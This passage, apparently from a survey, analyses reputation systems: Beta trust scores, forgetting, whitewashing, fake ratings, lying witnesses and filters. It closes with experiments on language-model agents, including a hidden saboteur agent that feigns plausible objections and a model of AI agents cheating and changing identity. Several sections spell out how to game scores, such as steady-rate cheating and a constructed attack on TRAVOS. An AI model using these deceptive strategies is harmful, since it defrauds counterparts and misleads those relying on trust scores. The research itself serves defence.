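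Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, report the name "traitors" for agents that build a record in order to cheat. A score is especially exposed to them if it gives old and recent conduct equal weight. The Beta system's answer is the forgetting factor λ, which shrinks the old counts whenever a new report arrives:

r(new) = λ · r(old) + successes in the latest report

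s(new) = λ · s(old) + failures in the latest report

With λ = 1 the system forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it keeps only the latest report. The operator needs to store just the two running totals. A success counts as 1 when it arrives, λ after one more report, λ² after two, and so on. Even an endless run of successes therefore adds up to no more than

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

which is 10 when λ is 0.9.

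Jøsang and Ismail tested the forgetting factor λ on an agent that receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, E rises to 0.963 and returns to 0.5 only after all 25 bad ratings. With λ = 0, E is 2/3 during the good ratings and drops to 1/3 at the first bad one. With λ = 0.9, their formulas give an E that peaks at 0.911, falls below 0.5 at the seventh bad rating, and ends at 0.139. Faster forgetting makes E react sooner but keeps it closer to 0.5.

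With λ = 0.9, the seller with 98 successes has a remembered record of almost exactly ten successes and an E of 0.917. The first fraud cuts the remembered successes to 9 and adds one failure, so E falls to 10/12, or 0.833. A second fraud lowers it to 0.758 and a third to 0.691, so the seller can cheat three buyers instead of 42.

| λ | Most evidence kept | Highest E | Lowest u | Buyers cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
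| 1 | no limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0 | 42 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.955 | 0.091 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.167 | 3 |

This protection has drawbacks. With λ = 0.9, no agent can score above 11/12, so a buyer whose stakes require an E of 0.95 could never trade. Uncertainty never falls below 0.167, the level of a seller with ten deals, even for a seller that has delivered steadily for years. The score also fluctuates more. An honest seller that succeeds 80% of the time averages an E of 0.75, but bad luck alone puts it under 0.7 about a quarter of the time.

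Forgetting also reduces the weight of old failures. After a hundred frauds in a row, a seller needs 235 good deals to reach a trust score of 0.7 if all past deals count equally, but only 13 if λ is 0.9.

The count of three victims assumes that each buyer's complaint arrives before the next sale. If twenty orders are open when the seller starts cheating, it can defraud all twenty buyers, whatever the value of λ. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, study cheats who exploit this delay and find that doing so is an effective way to leave a market.

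### Cheating at a steady rate

A more patient seller never uses up its record. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, analyse a cheat that cooperates until its score reaches the trustor's bar T, cheats once, and then repairs the score. They prove that against a Beta score each fraud takes

T/(1 − T)

successes to repair. The reason is simple: a score that stands at T stays there if a share T of the new deals succeeds. At a bar of 0.7 the cheat needs 2.33 successes per fraud, or seven for every three. A bar of 0.9 raises this to nine. The cost never rises however long the pattern goes on, and the cheat needs to know nothing about the system except the bar.

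In their model, a cheating seller can still find partners when its score is below the threshold. If buyers refuse such sellers, the cheat must keep its score high enough that a fraud won't take it below the threshold. Without forgetting, this margin makes no difference in the long run, and three deals in ten can still fail. With λ = 0.9, each fraud lowers the score much more, and a seller that cheats whenever it can do so without dropping below 0.7 gets away with it in one deal in five. Forgetting is far more effective against a sudden burst of fraud than against occasional fraud spread over time.

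Salehi-Abari and White find the same weakness in FIRE, a model that gives recent ratings exponentially more weight, and in a model that Yu and Singh published in 2000, where each success or failure moves the score by a preset step. Designers can make the attack harder in Yu and Singh's model by changing the steps. With steps of 0.1 for a success and 0.2 for a failure, an agent needs three successes to repair its score after a fraud, while with steps of 0.025 and 0.35 it needs eighteen. Salehi-Abari and White propose a model that shrinks the reward and raises the penalty after every failure, so that each repair takes longer than the last. However, an honest agent that fails by accident also takes longer to recover each time, and a cheat can avoid the delay by changing its name.

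### Many small deals and one large fraud

The counts also leave out the size of the deals. Suppose the 98 good deals were worth 10 each, and the seller then takes 1,000 for goods it never sends. E falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. If the operator instead weights feedback by value, so that a deal worth 10 counts as one unit, the fraud counts as 100 failures and E falls to 0.495.

That punishes the seller afterwards, but the victim still saw a score of 0.99 before paying. To warn that buyer, the system would have to weight past deals by their value relative to the deal on offer. If a successful deal worth 1,000 counts as one success, the 98 small deals add up to 0.98 of a success, E is 0.664, and a buyer who requires at least 0.7 stays away. A single published score cannot show that the same record can justify a small purchase but not a large one.

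### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing raises the score of any agent with more failures than successes. When buyers require a minimum score, it can also help an agent with more successes than failures. For example, a seller with eight successes and six failures has an E of 0.563. If it can get small trial orders, it needs eight more successes to reach 0.7 under its old name, but only two under a new one.

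A lower base rate makes a new name worth less, but starting newcomers at the community's average can make it worth more. If the average is 0.9, every agent with a score below 0.9 would gain by rejoining under a new name.

Treating newcomers badly also does harm, because most of them may be honest. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how large that harm has to be. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take a new name for free. In each period, a fixed share of the players leaves and new ones replace them.

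If names were permanent, players could defect against anyone who had misbehaved in the previous round, and almost everyone would cooperate. If players can change names at will, a cheat can escape that punishment by taking a new one. A harsher rule, under which everybody defects forever once anybody has defected, deters cheating in theory, but in a large population somebody soon defects by mistake and cooperation collapses.

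The paper calls the surviving convention "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. An established player that cheats and changes its name becomes a newcomer again, and the defections it then faces cancel the gain from cheating. If players stay for ten periods on average, established players need to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. The average payoff per period is then 0.947 instead of 1. Over its lifetime, each player loses about half the payoff of one cooperative meeting.

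Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) does noticeably better when the population is large and mistakes are rare. Any workable convention must leave newcomers sufficiently worse off than established players, or players would gain by cheating and returning as newcomers. Letting established players exploit newcomers achieves this with the smallest total loss, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to another player. The theorem assumes a public and accurate history, so it does not cover false reports.

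An entry fee could replace the dues, but players value money differently. Suppose the rich value a unit of money at a hundredth of what the poor do. Since a player gains 1 by defecting once, the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the rich. That would keep out a poor player who expects to stay ten periods and so can gain only 10 by joining. Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Players then distrust anyone without such a pseudonym, and honest newcomers no longer have to pay dues.

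### Fake customers

An agent that can create many names can also use them to report invented successes for itself. Two invented successes raise a newcomer's E to 0.75, above the threshold of 0.7. A cautious trustor that looks only at belief requires five, which raise b to 5/7. Invented successes can also replace the honest deals in the steady attack, with seven of them offsetting three frauds.

The cost of covering up a fraud therefore depends on the cost of posting a false rating. *AgentValve* (2026) reports the network fees for posting feedback under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. The standard's contracts have been live on Ethereum since January 2026. The median fee per feedback record is $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0042 on BNB Chain. With a trust threshold of 0.7, covering up one fraud would cost about 13 cents on Ethereum and 1 cent on BNB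 Chain.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend that systems require proof of a real transaction behind each rating. This makes false ratings harder to produce, but colluding accounts can still trade with each other. Discounting helps more, because a trustor that weights reports by its belief in the witness ignores accounts without a record. The attacker can respond by having its accounts first build a record of rating other sellers accurately.

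Another defence counts only the trust that reaches an agent from people the buyer already has reason to trust. Fake accounts can praise each other without limit, but they cannot increase the trust that honest agents extend to the group. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings of this kind from payments. It simulates attacks on 813 buyers using 157 days of blockchain records, which include 66 million payments by AI agents worth $6.1 million in total. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard rule that relies on buyers with similar histories.

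### Does the score reward good behaviour?

A list of known attacks can miss one, so Hazard and Singh use a computer to search for the best way to exploit each system. A self-interested target repeatedly decides whether to do a favour that leaves it worse off, and the other agent then rewards the target according to the target's score. The program tries every sequence of favours and refusals, up to a length that covers 95% of the target's future gains, and records how the most profitable sequence changes the score. More patient targets have a higher discount factor, which is the weight they give the next round relative to the present one.

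The paper evaluates systems by four criteria. Monotonicity means that better partners should end up with better scores. Unambiguity requires each kind of agent to have exactly one long-run score, whatever the rater believed at first. Accuracy measures how far the score is from that long-run value after one more interaction, averaged over all starting scores. Convergence measures how quickly the error shrinks once the score is close to the long-run value.

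The Beta score did badly when rewards were proportional to it. Targets typically did no favours and ran their reputations down, so patient and impatient agents both ended up with scores near the bottom. The average error was 0.45 of the possible range, and each round removed only about a tenth of the remaining error. The score did better when rewards were proportional to the square root of the score, which gives a decent reward to everyone except the lowest-rated agents. Patient targets then earned better scores, but the error was still about 0.4. A rival model that estimates each agent's patience directly had an error of 0.02. Hazard and Singh acknowledge that its designers had moral hazard in mind, so its success is no surprise.

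The proportional reward can fail because a single favour raises the score only slightly. Under Jøsang's older score, r/(r + s + 1), a favour after ten interactions makes the score 1/12 higher than a refusal would, and the difference shrinks as more interactions follow. Suppose a favour lowers the target's utility by 10, a perfect score adds 18 per round, and the target values each round at 0.8 of the one before. The extra rewards from one favour then total about 6, so the target does better by refusing. It would gain from doing a favour that lowered its utility by only 5, so the result depends on the sizes of the loss and the reward as well as on the score.

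The same calculation gives a second argument for forgetting, because without it the agents with the longest records have the least reason to behave well. After a hundred interactions, one more favour hardly changes the score, and the future rewards from it are worth only 0.85. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, those rewards stay at about 5.8 however long the record becomes.

### AI agents that can abandon their identity

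*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies when reputation alone can deter an AI agent from cheating if nobody can tie it to a responsible person or company. In the model, an agent's reputation consists of its average score and the depth of the record behind it, which together determine the volume of business customers entrust to it. An honest agent earns a fee on that volume and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its future score. A cheating agent immediately takes a share of that volume, pays a fixed cost and, in the main version of the model, starts again with an almost empty record.

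A better reputation therefore increases both the future fees the agent would lose by cheating and the amount it can steal. Which effect is stronger depends on the numbers. Gatta and colleagues obtain an exact answer for the limiting case in which reputations change extremely slowly. If θ is the share the agent can steal, f the fee and β the discount factor, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

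θ > f/(1 − β)

The right-hand side is the present value of all future fees on one unit of business. In the paper's baseline, a theft takes 70% of the volume and the fee is 6%. At β = 0.9, future fees are worth 60% of the volume, less than the theft, so temptation grows as the reputation improves. At β = 0.95 they are worth 120%, and a good reputation keeps the agent honest. Since β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, a busy agent has more reason to stay honest.

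The baseline also includes a restart cost of 0.05 and gives a new identity 1% of the maximum volume. At β = 0.9, cheating is then profitable for any agent that handles more than about 45% of the maximum volume. A trustor that raised its threshold for trusting agents to protect itself would choose the agents with the most to gain from cheating.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can remove the gain from cheating. In the same limiting case, a deposit of 10% of the volume does so at every level of reputation if tying up the money costs the agent 3% per period. The deposit also burdens honest agents, who, in the model, respond by spending less on quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise setting it no higher than necessary.

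One of their results seems to contradict the usual worry about whitewashing. In their numerical solutions, agents generally have less reason to cheat when they must restart under a new name than when they continue under the old one, because under the old name a fraud counts as just one bad rating and the agent keeps its long record. The result is an argument against mild penalties, and it holds only if a new name starts with almost no reputation. The model also fixes in advance whether a cheat keeps its name or changes it, whereas a real cheat would choose the better option.

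The model's parameters are illustrative and do not come from market data. The model also leaves out false ratings. If an agent could use cheap false ratings to start a new identity at 8% of the maximum volume instead of 1%, then at β = 0.9 its best strategy would be to cheat in every period and change its name each time.

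## What simulations of agent markets and networks found

In a simulation, a researcher programs agents and lets them trade or answer each other's questions. The researcher decides how often each agent cooperates or lies, so they know the true success rate that a trust score is supposed to estimate. The programmed cheats are usually much simpler than the strategic cheats in game theory, but a simulation can include many of them at once, along with witnesses who report on them.

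### A community that drops bad neighbours

Yu and Singh tested their 2002 model on communities of 100 to 500 agents that answer each other's queries. In each round, a randomly chosen agent sends a query to its neighbours, who answer it or refer the agent to others. Referral chains can have up to six links. The program rates an answer by how well it matches the interests of the agent that asked. Each agent picks four neighbours from up to twelve acquaintances and occasionally replaces neighbours whose expertise doesn't suit it.

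Every agent also has a cooperativeness between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it answers a query it is able to answer. Dempster's rule combines the opinions about an agent from all agents that have it as a neighbour, and the agent's reputation is the resulting belief minus the resulting disbelief. An agent that is nobody's neighbour has a reputation of 0.

In the first run, 100 fully cooperative agents exchanged 50,000 queries. Their average reputation rose quickly, then fell and settled at a low level, although no agent had misbehaved. Yu and Singh had predicted that the average would settle once the agents found suitable neighbours. It probably settled low because many agents came to prefer the same few experts, which left the others with no neighbours and a reputation of 0.

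The second run followed one agent that cooperated fully for 25,000 queries and earned a high reputation, then cut its cooperativeness from 1 to 0.25. Its reputation fell sharply and ended at 0 because every neighbour had dropped it. This protected the other agents, but left the cheat with the same score as a newcomer. Yu and Singh suggested that agents could keep blacklists to tell the two apart, but did not test this.

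They then repeated the betrayal in groups of 20 and 100 agents. Relative to the number of queries each agent had sent, the cheat's reputation fell faster in the smaller group. It then stayed near −0.5 in that group but returned to 0 in the larger one. Some agents in the smaller group still had to deal with the cheat because they had few alternatives, and they remembered how it behaved, while every agent in the larger group could find a better neighbour and soon forgot the cheat.

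The last runs varied the share of non-cooperative agents over 100,000 queries. With 20% non-cooperative agents, the average reputation settled at a high level, and did so faster than with 60% or 100%. Yu and Singh wanted to find the share at which a stable community breaks down, but they could not locate it by testing only three widely spaced values.

These runs show that agents can isolate a bad partner without a central authority. They provide little evidence about the Beta score, because the belief masses came from quality thresholds rather than counts of successes and failures. The bad agents' only fault was failing to answer, every witness was honest, and the runs included no other trust method for comparison.

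### Witnesses that lie

A year later, Yu and Singh added lying witnesses. Their community again had 100 agents with four neighbours each, but now 30 of them misreported their ratings in one of three ways. If the true rating is x, between 0 and 1, and α sets the degree of exaggeration, the false ratings are

complementary: 1 − x

exaggerated positive: x + α(1 − x)

exaggerated negative: x − αx/(1 − α)

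There were ten liars of each kind. With α at 0.1, a trustee that deserves a rating of 0.8 gets 0.2 from the first kind, 0.82 from the second and 0.71 from the third, so only the first kind distorts the rating much.

To reduce the liars' influence, Yu and Singh adapted the weighted-majority algorithm, a method from machine learning for combining the predictions of several advisers. The trustor gives each witness a weight w, which starts at 1. It multiplies the witness's belief and disbelief by w, moves the rest to the undecided mass, and combines the reports with Dempster's rule. After dealing with the trustee itself, it compares its own rating ρ with the probability of T that each witness's report implied, and multiplies that witness's weight by

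θ = 1 − |probability − ρ|/2

Suppose a witness reports 0.1 for a trustee that turns out to deserve 0.9. The difference is 0.8, so θ is 0.6, and three such lies reduce the weight to 0.22.

Ten randomly chosen agents used this method to judge all the others. After 5,000 rounds, the average weight of the complementary liars had fallen from 1 to about 0.2, while honest witnesses had kept almost all of theirs. The average error, the distance between the predicted and the actual rating, fell from 0.31 at the start to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000. Adding witnesses reduced the error much less, from 0.20 with one witness to 0.17 with six at 5,000 rounds.

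It is hard to tell how much of this improvement the weights produced, because Yu and Singh report no run without them. All agents started out completely undecided about each other, so their predictions would have improved with experience even if every weight had stayed at 1.

The weights can also never rise, since θ is at most 1. An honest witness whose reports differ from the trustor's experience by 0.1, through bad luck alone, drops to a weight of 0.36 after twenty reports. This would do no harm in the original algorithm, because the prediction is a weighted average and only relative weights matter. In Yu and Singh's version, a low weight moves the report's belief mass to uncertainty, so a trustor could gradually end up ignoring all witnesses.

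### Filtering out the minority

In 2004, Andrew Whitby, Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska extended the Beta Reputation System with a filter that needs no history of each witness. The system pools all reports about a seller and computes the expected success rate E. It then takes the Beta distribution of each witness's report and cuts off the extreme 1% at each end. If E lies outside the range that is left, the system discards the report. It repeats this with the remaining reports until it discards no more.

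Suppose ten witnesses have each had ten deals with a seller who always delivers. Eight report ten successes, and two liars report ten failures. The pooled E is 81/102, or 0.794. This lies within an honest witness's range, 0.658 to 0.999, but outside a liar's, 0.001 to 0.342, so the filter discards the two liars' reports and E rises to 0.988. With four liars, the pooled E is 0.598, which lies outside both ranges, so the filter discards all ten reports.

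The filter is therefore less robust than its reliance on a majority suggests, and longer records weaken it further because they narrow each witness's range. The table shows the share of liars above which the filter discards honest reports on the first pass. It uses the same calculation for a large number of witnesses, with a 1% cut-off and a stricter one of 10% at the lower end.

| Deals per witness | Limit on liars, 1% cut-off | Limit on liars, 10% cut-off |
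|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 32% |
| 10 | 34% | 19% |
| 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 9% | 4% |

These limits apply when a seller always delivers and liars always say the opposite. When a seller's results are mixed, both liars and honest witnesses have less extreme records, so liars are harder to identify but honest witnesses are safer.

In *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen tested the filter in a simulated market with 90 buyers and six sellers over 60 days. Two sellers always delivered, two cheated in 25% of their deals, and two cheated in 50%. Each buyer made 20, 40 or 60 purchases, and every day six newcomers replaced six of the buyers. Some buyers were dishonest and rated sellers unfairly.

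When half of the buyers were dishonest, the filter separated honest from dishonest buyers about as well as guessing. When most were dishonest, it did much worse than guessing, because it kept the liars and rejected the honest buyers. In a longer run of 120 days with 50% liars, the filter ended up rejecting nearly every buyer. The share of liars it missed approached zero, but the share of honest buyers it rejected rose towards 100%.

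Even when only 20% of buyers lied, the filter began to discard some honest buyers' reports after 20 to 40 days, and it discarded more of them when buyers rated more often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the upper end of the range. A seller with 500 successes and no failures has an E of 0.998, but the range for a buyer who has had three good deals with this seller ends at 0.9975. The filter therefore discards the buyer's report, although it agrees perfectly with all the others.

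The settings may have contributed to these failures. The paper's text gives the lower cut-off as 10%, but its illustration of the filter shows 1%. If the simulation used 10%, the filter discarded honest buyers considerably sooner than it would have at 1%.

### How TRAVOS learns each witness's accuracy

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) introduced TRAVOS, which weights a witness's report by how the trustor's own deals went after similar reports from the same witness. Reports count as similar if their expected success rates fall into the same one of five bins, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1. The outcomes of those deals give a Beta distribution, and the weight is the share of that distribution inside the bin.

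With no history, the distribution is uniform, so an unknown witness starts with a weight of 0.2. If a witness's reports fall between 0.6 and 0.8 and seven of the trustor's next ten deals succeed, the weight rises to 0.54. After 70 successes in 100 deals, it reaches about 0.97. The trustor therefore needs a lot of experience with each witness in each bin. Even that isn't enough if the sellers succeed exactly 80% of the time, which is the border between two bins. About half of the distribution will then always lie outside the witness's bin, so even a perfectly honest witness will not get a weight much above 0.5.

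TRAVOS pulls reports with low weights towards the uniform distribution, so a report of eight successes and two failures from an unknown witness shrinks to about half a success and a quarter of a failure. The next table shows the effect on two much larger reports with no failures.

| Weight | Counts left from 100 successes | Counts left from 10,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 successes, 0.4 failures | 1.1 successes, 0.4 failures |
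| 0.75 | 13.9 successes, 1.3 failures | 16.5 successes, 1.5 failures |
| 0.95 | 55 successes, 1.0 failures | 111 successes, 1.9 failures |

A witness gains little by inflating the counts it reports, whereas it would gain more if those counts were simply scaled. The small number of failures is a by-product of pulling the mean towards 0.5. Teacy calls the procedure a heuristic, and his later model TRAVOS-C replaces it with one that follows from Bayes' rule.

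Teacy's thesis compares TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System, including its filter. The simulation has 101 sellers, whose true success rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses report what they have seen, noisy ones add random errors, and liars replace the expected success rate E with 1 − E. The buyer has never dealt with the sellers, so it relies on the witnesses alone. Its error is the average distance between its estimate and the true rate, over 50 runs. A buyer who ignored the witnesses and always guessed 0.5 would have an error of 0.25, and one who believed every lie would have an error of about 0.5.

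Whenever liars took part, TRAVOS had an error no larger than the Beta system's, and its error shrank as the buyer gained experience with the witnesses, up to 200 interactions with each. The Beta system's error stayed the same because its filter does not track individual witnesses. Both systems did better than the constant guess when ten of the twenty witnesses lied, but worse when all twenty lied, though TRAVOS was worse by a smaller margin.

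Noisy witnesses misled both systems less. The Beta system did slightly better when all the witnesses were noisy and the buyer had dealt with each fewer than ten times. Random errors tend to cancel out when a system adds up many reports, so a system that distrusts unknown witnesses discards useful information.

In another test, the buyer had up to 20 deals with each seller and 10 interactions with each witness. When half of the witnesses lied, a buyer who combined its own experience with the witnesses' reports was for a time less accurate than one who ignored the witnesses. This effect disappeared when the buyer had 20 interactions with each witness. Bad advice can therefore do harm early on, when a buyer most needs advice, even in a system designed to discount it.

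### Three methods in one market

Zhang and colleagues tested TRAVOS, the filter, and Zhang and Cohen's model in the same simulated 60-day market. Zhang and Cohen's model checks advisers against both the buyer and the majority. Buyers converted ratings into masses by the standard rule and discounted those masses by their trust in the adviser, except under the filter, which counts every report it keeps in full. They considered a seller trustworthy if its score was above 0.7.

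The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which shows how well each method identified dishonest buyers. It ranges from −1, when every label is wrong, through 0 for guessing, to 1, when every label is right. If 27 of the 90 buyers are dishonest, and a method correctly identifies 20 of them but mislabels six honest buyers as dishonest, the coefficient is 0.65.

Zhang and Cohen's model had the highest coefficient at every share of dishonest buyers from 20% to 80%. TRAVOS came second and the filter last. The buyers' profits and their share of successful deals followed much the same pattern.

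With 30% dishonest buyers, the filter did much better than TRAVOS during the first ten days, when buyers had little experience to check their advisers against, but it fell behind after about 30 days. In a market with high buyer turnover, many buyers are always this inexperienced, so the filter may suit such a market better than the overall ranking suggests.

TRAVOS also had trouble with sellers that changed their behaviour. In 500 runs for each type of seller, some sellers cheated at a steady rate, some went from honest to dishonest, and some did the reverse. Zhang and Cohen's model improved steadily and its results hardly varied between types, whereas TRAVOS's performance dropped sharply after day 45. When all sellers switched once from honest to dishonest, TRAVOS ended up little better than guessing. It weights witnesses by comparing their old reports with new outcomes, so when a seller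 turns dishonest, every witness who truthfully praised it appears to have lied. The switch from dishonest to honest did less damage, because buyers had already excluded those sellers from their auctions.

There are good reasons to discount the winner's margin. Two of the three authors designed the winning model. They tuned its weight on private experience and the number of bins in TRAVOS for the best results, but left the filter at what they took to be its recommended settings. Their model also relied entirely on private experience once more than half of the buyers were dishonest, but a real buyer doesn't know that share and so could not tune the weight to it. The paper also describes the accuracy of a witness in TRAVOS as the mean of the Beta distribution, while Teacy defines it as the share of the distribution inside the bin. If the program followed the paper's description, it tested a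 different method from Teacy's.

The comparison is stronger evidence of the methods' weaknesses than of their ranking. The filter's collapse at 50% liars and TRAVOS's trouble with changing sellers both follow from how the methods work, so an independent team simulating the same conditions should reproduce them.

### What the programmer decides

Simulations can show that a method is bad more reliably than they can show that it is good. A method that fails against a liar who simply reverses every rating is unlikely to do better against a more cunning one, but success in that test proves little. Zhang (2013), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, notes that designers have claimed that their methods handle unfair ratings very effectively, while later critics argue that more intelligent attacks can defeat them.

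Such an attack on TRAVOS is easy to construct. Suppose a witness truthfully recommends good sellers, and 45 of the trustor's next 50 deals with them succeed. The witness's weight for reports between 0.8 and 1 is then 0.96. If the witness now invents 100 successes for a fraudulent friend, the correction leaves about 60 of them, and the friend's E is 0.97. After the friend has cheated the trustor once, the witness's weight is still 0.92, so the witness can go on to recommend another fraudulent seller. Teacy's simulations didn't include this attack, because the liars in them lied about everyone from the start.

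The ranking of trust models can also reverse depending on how witnesses lie. If a witness always reports 1 − E, a trustor who notices the pattern can recover E exactly, since a reported 0.1 means 0.9. TRAVOS can at most ignore such witnesses, which leaves it with an error of 0.25 when all twenty lie. BLADE, a model that Kevin Regan, Pascal Poupart and Cohen published in 2006, learns how each adviser's ratings relate to a seller's actual qualities and uses that relation to reinterpret them. HABIT, a later model by Teacy and others, also learns the statistical relation between reports and behaviour. Such models should do very well against the liars that hurt TRAVOS most, but they lose this advantage against liars who invent reports at random, because there is no pattern to learn.

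Even without any liars, the choice of sellers affects the result. Celestini (2013), in *On the Analysis and Evaluation of Trust and Reputation Systems*, simulates the Beta score and a maximum-likelihood score, which is the raw share of successes, for agents with fixed success rates between 0 and 1. In this simple case the average squared error can be calculated exactly. For a seller with a true success rate p and n deals on record, it is

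Beta score: [n·p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²] / (n + 2)²

raw share: p(1 − p)/n

With ten deals, the Beta score is more accurate for sellers whose true rate lies between about 0.14 and 0.86, and the raw share is more accurate for all others. At p = 0.5, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 0.13 for the Beta score and 0.16 for the raw share. At p = 0.95, the typical error is 0.094 for the Beta score and 0.069 for the raw share. More deals reduce both errors but barely change the range in which the Beta score is more accurate.

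The 101 sellers in Teacy's simulated market have delivery rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The uniform starting distribution assumes this same spread, so the market favors any score built on it. In a market where nearly every seller delivers more than nine times in ten, the raw share of past successes would predict better than the standard Beta score, unless the operator raised the base rate to match the sellers' high delivery rates.

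## What experiments with language-model agents found

A simulation records whether each interaction succeeded, and a fixed rule turns the trust score into a decision. Agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually have neither a recorded outcome nor a fixed rule. They work with text, such as arguments, answers and product descriptions, and someone has to read it and record a success or a failure before the Beta formula can be applied. The agent then receives the score as a line in its prompt, the text that contains its instructions, and may or may not act on it.

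### Judging success from text

An agent's record of successes and failures can mislead even when a task comes with its own test, such as whether a program produces the right output. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark score shows only whether the grader awarded credit, and that a fault in the test or its packaging may cause a failure. It proposes checking whether a recorded score is reproducible, earned, honest and consistent with the benchmark's grading logic.

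Collecting more records doesn't remove a judge's labelling errors. If a judge mislabels one outcome in ten, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed 86% of the time. As the record grows, the estimate E settles at 0.86 and the uncertainty u shrinks towards zero, so the trustor becomes more certain of the wrong figure.

Many designers use a language model to judge other agents. In RepuNet, the system from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), a model describes another agent's trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence in words, then writes five numbers, one for each level from "very bad" to "very good". The format resembles the counts in Jøsang and Haller's Dirichlet system, except that the model writes the numbers itself instead of a program adding up ratings.

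In *DRF*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) have language-model agents rate each other's solutions, and give more weight to ratings from agents with a good reputation. They update reputation with a threshold rule instead of a Beta score. An agent gains reputation if its rating w reaches the threshold. Otherwise its reputation drops from R to R − β·w·R, where β sets the severity. Lou and colleagues write that a worse rating brings a larger drop, but their formula makes the drop smaller. With R = 0.8 and β = 0.5, a rating of 0.4 lowers the reputation to 0.64, while a rating of 0 leaves it at 0.8.

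*Agoran* (2025), a marketplace in which agents negotiate over mobile-network services, is designed to score trust with fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. Agreeing with a central mediator's decision counts for 15% of the score, and communicating coherently counts for 85%. The rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but an agent that lies coherently could score well.

### A negotiation with a hidden saboteur

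*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of the Beta score with real models. Five parties negotiate the terms of a project, such as a network of freight hubs. They must settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a private minimum. The parties take turns proposing a deal, for up to 15 rounds. A deal passes if four of the five accept it, so it takes two rejections to block one.

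One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail and hides this by raising plausible objections. At least seven of the possible deals satisfy all four honest parties, who could pass any of them without the saboteur. The same parties play 20 games, and each experimental condition repeats this series ten times. Agents don't see transcripts of earlier games, so their trust scores are all they remember of each other.

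After each game, every agent reads the transcript and counts positive and negative events for each counterpart. A counterpart earns a positive count if, for example, it accepts an offer that meets its own stated conditions. It earns a negative one if it demands option X but, when somebody offers X, rejects it in favour of Y. Refusing a deal is not in itself a negative event. A program then computes the Beta mean from these counts, using a uniform prior and a forgetting factor of 0.9.

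Before adding a game's counts to the record, the program divides them by their total, so each game with any evidence contributes exactly one unit. This prevents one long game from dominating the record, but it discards how much evidence each game provided. A party with a single positive event in a game adds a full success, while a party with nine positive events and one negative adds only 0.9 of a success and 0.1 of a failure.

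Sarker and colleagues compared this method with two others in which the language model computes the score itself. The rubric method prescribes five measures, such as how often a party cast a deciding vote against a deal. The free-form method lets the model choose the criteria. An agent detects the saboteur if it scores the saboteur lower than each of the three other honest parties. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows detection rates over all 20 games. The ranges cover prompts with and without guidance on using the scores. For the Beta method, the paper gives a single range covering the first two models.

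| Model | Beta | Rubric | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 89.5–95.4% | 74.0–76.9% | 97.8–98.1% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 89.5–95.4% | 95.5–97.4% | 75.1–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.9–97.4% | 93.6–96.3% | 94.0–96.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 97.8–98.0% | 92.5–96.8% | 95.8–99.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, non-reasoning | 74.4–81.9% | 89.8–93.5% | 92.8–97.1% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, non-reasoning | 88.0–91.0% | 53.6–66.8% | 47.5–57.1% |

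The Beta method was rarely the best, but it never failed badly. Sarker and colleagues call it reliable in every condition. That is true for the two models they focus on, but it was the weakest of the three methods with the non-reasoning Grok, which answers without first working through the problem.

The Beta method's strength seems to come from its fixed list of events. Under free-form scoring with guidance, Grok agents told to bargain hard gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while more accommodating agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often read the saboteur's constant refusals as a sign of reliability. With the Beta method, the difference between the two roles was at most 0.063 for every model.

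### The trust-agreement gap

Detecting the saboteur did little by itself to produce deals. Agents in the scores-only condition saw their trust scores and a short definition of trust. Guided agents also received advice on using the scores. They were to doubt the motives of a party with a low score, and to treat an acceptable deal from trusted parties as probably close to the best available. They were also to give up on winning the vote of a party that never keeps its word, and to satisfy everyone else.

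Sarker and colleagues focus on Gemini and the reasoning version of Grok. The other two reasoning models reached a deal in over 94% of games even without trust scores, and the non-reasoning models often accepted deals below their own minimum. The next table shows how often games ended in a deal when agents used the Beta method.

| Model and honest parties | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
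|---|---|---|---|
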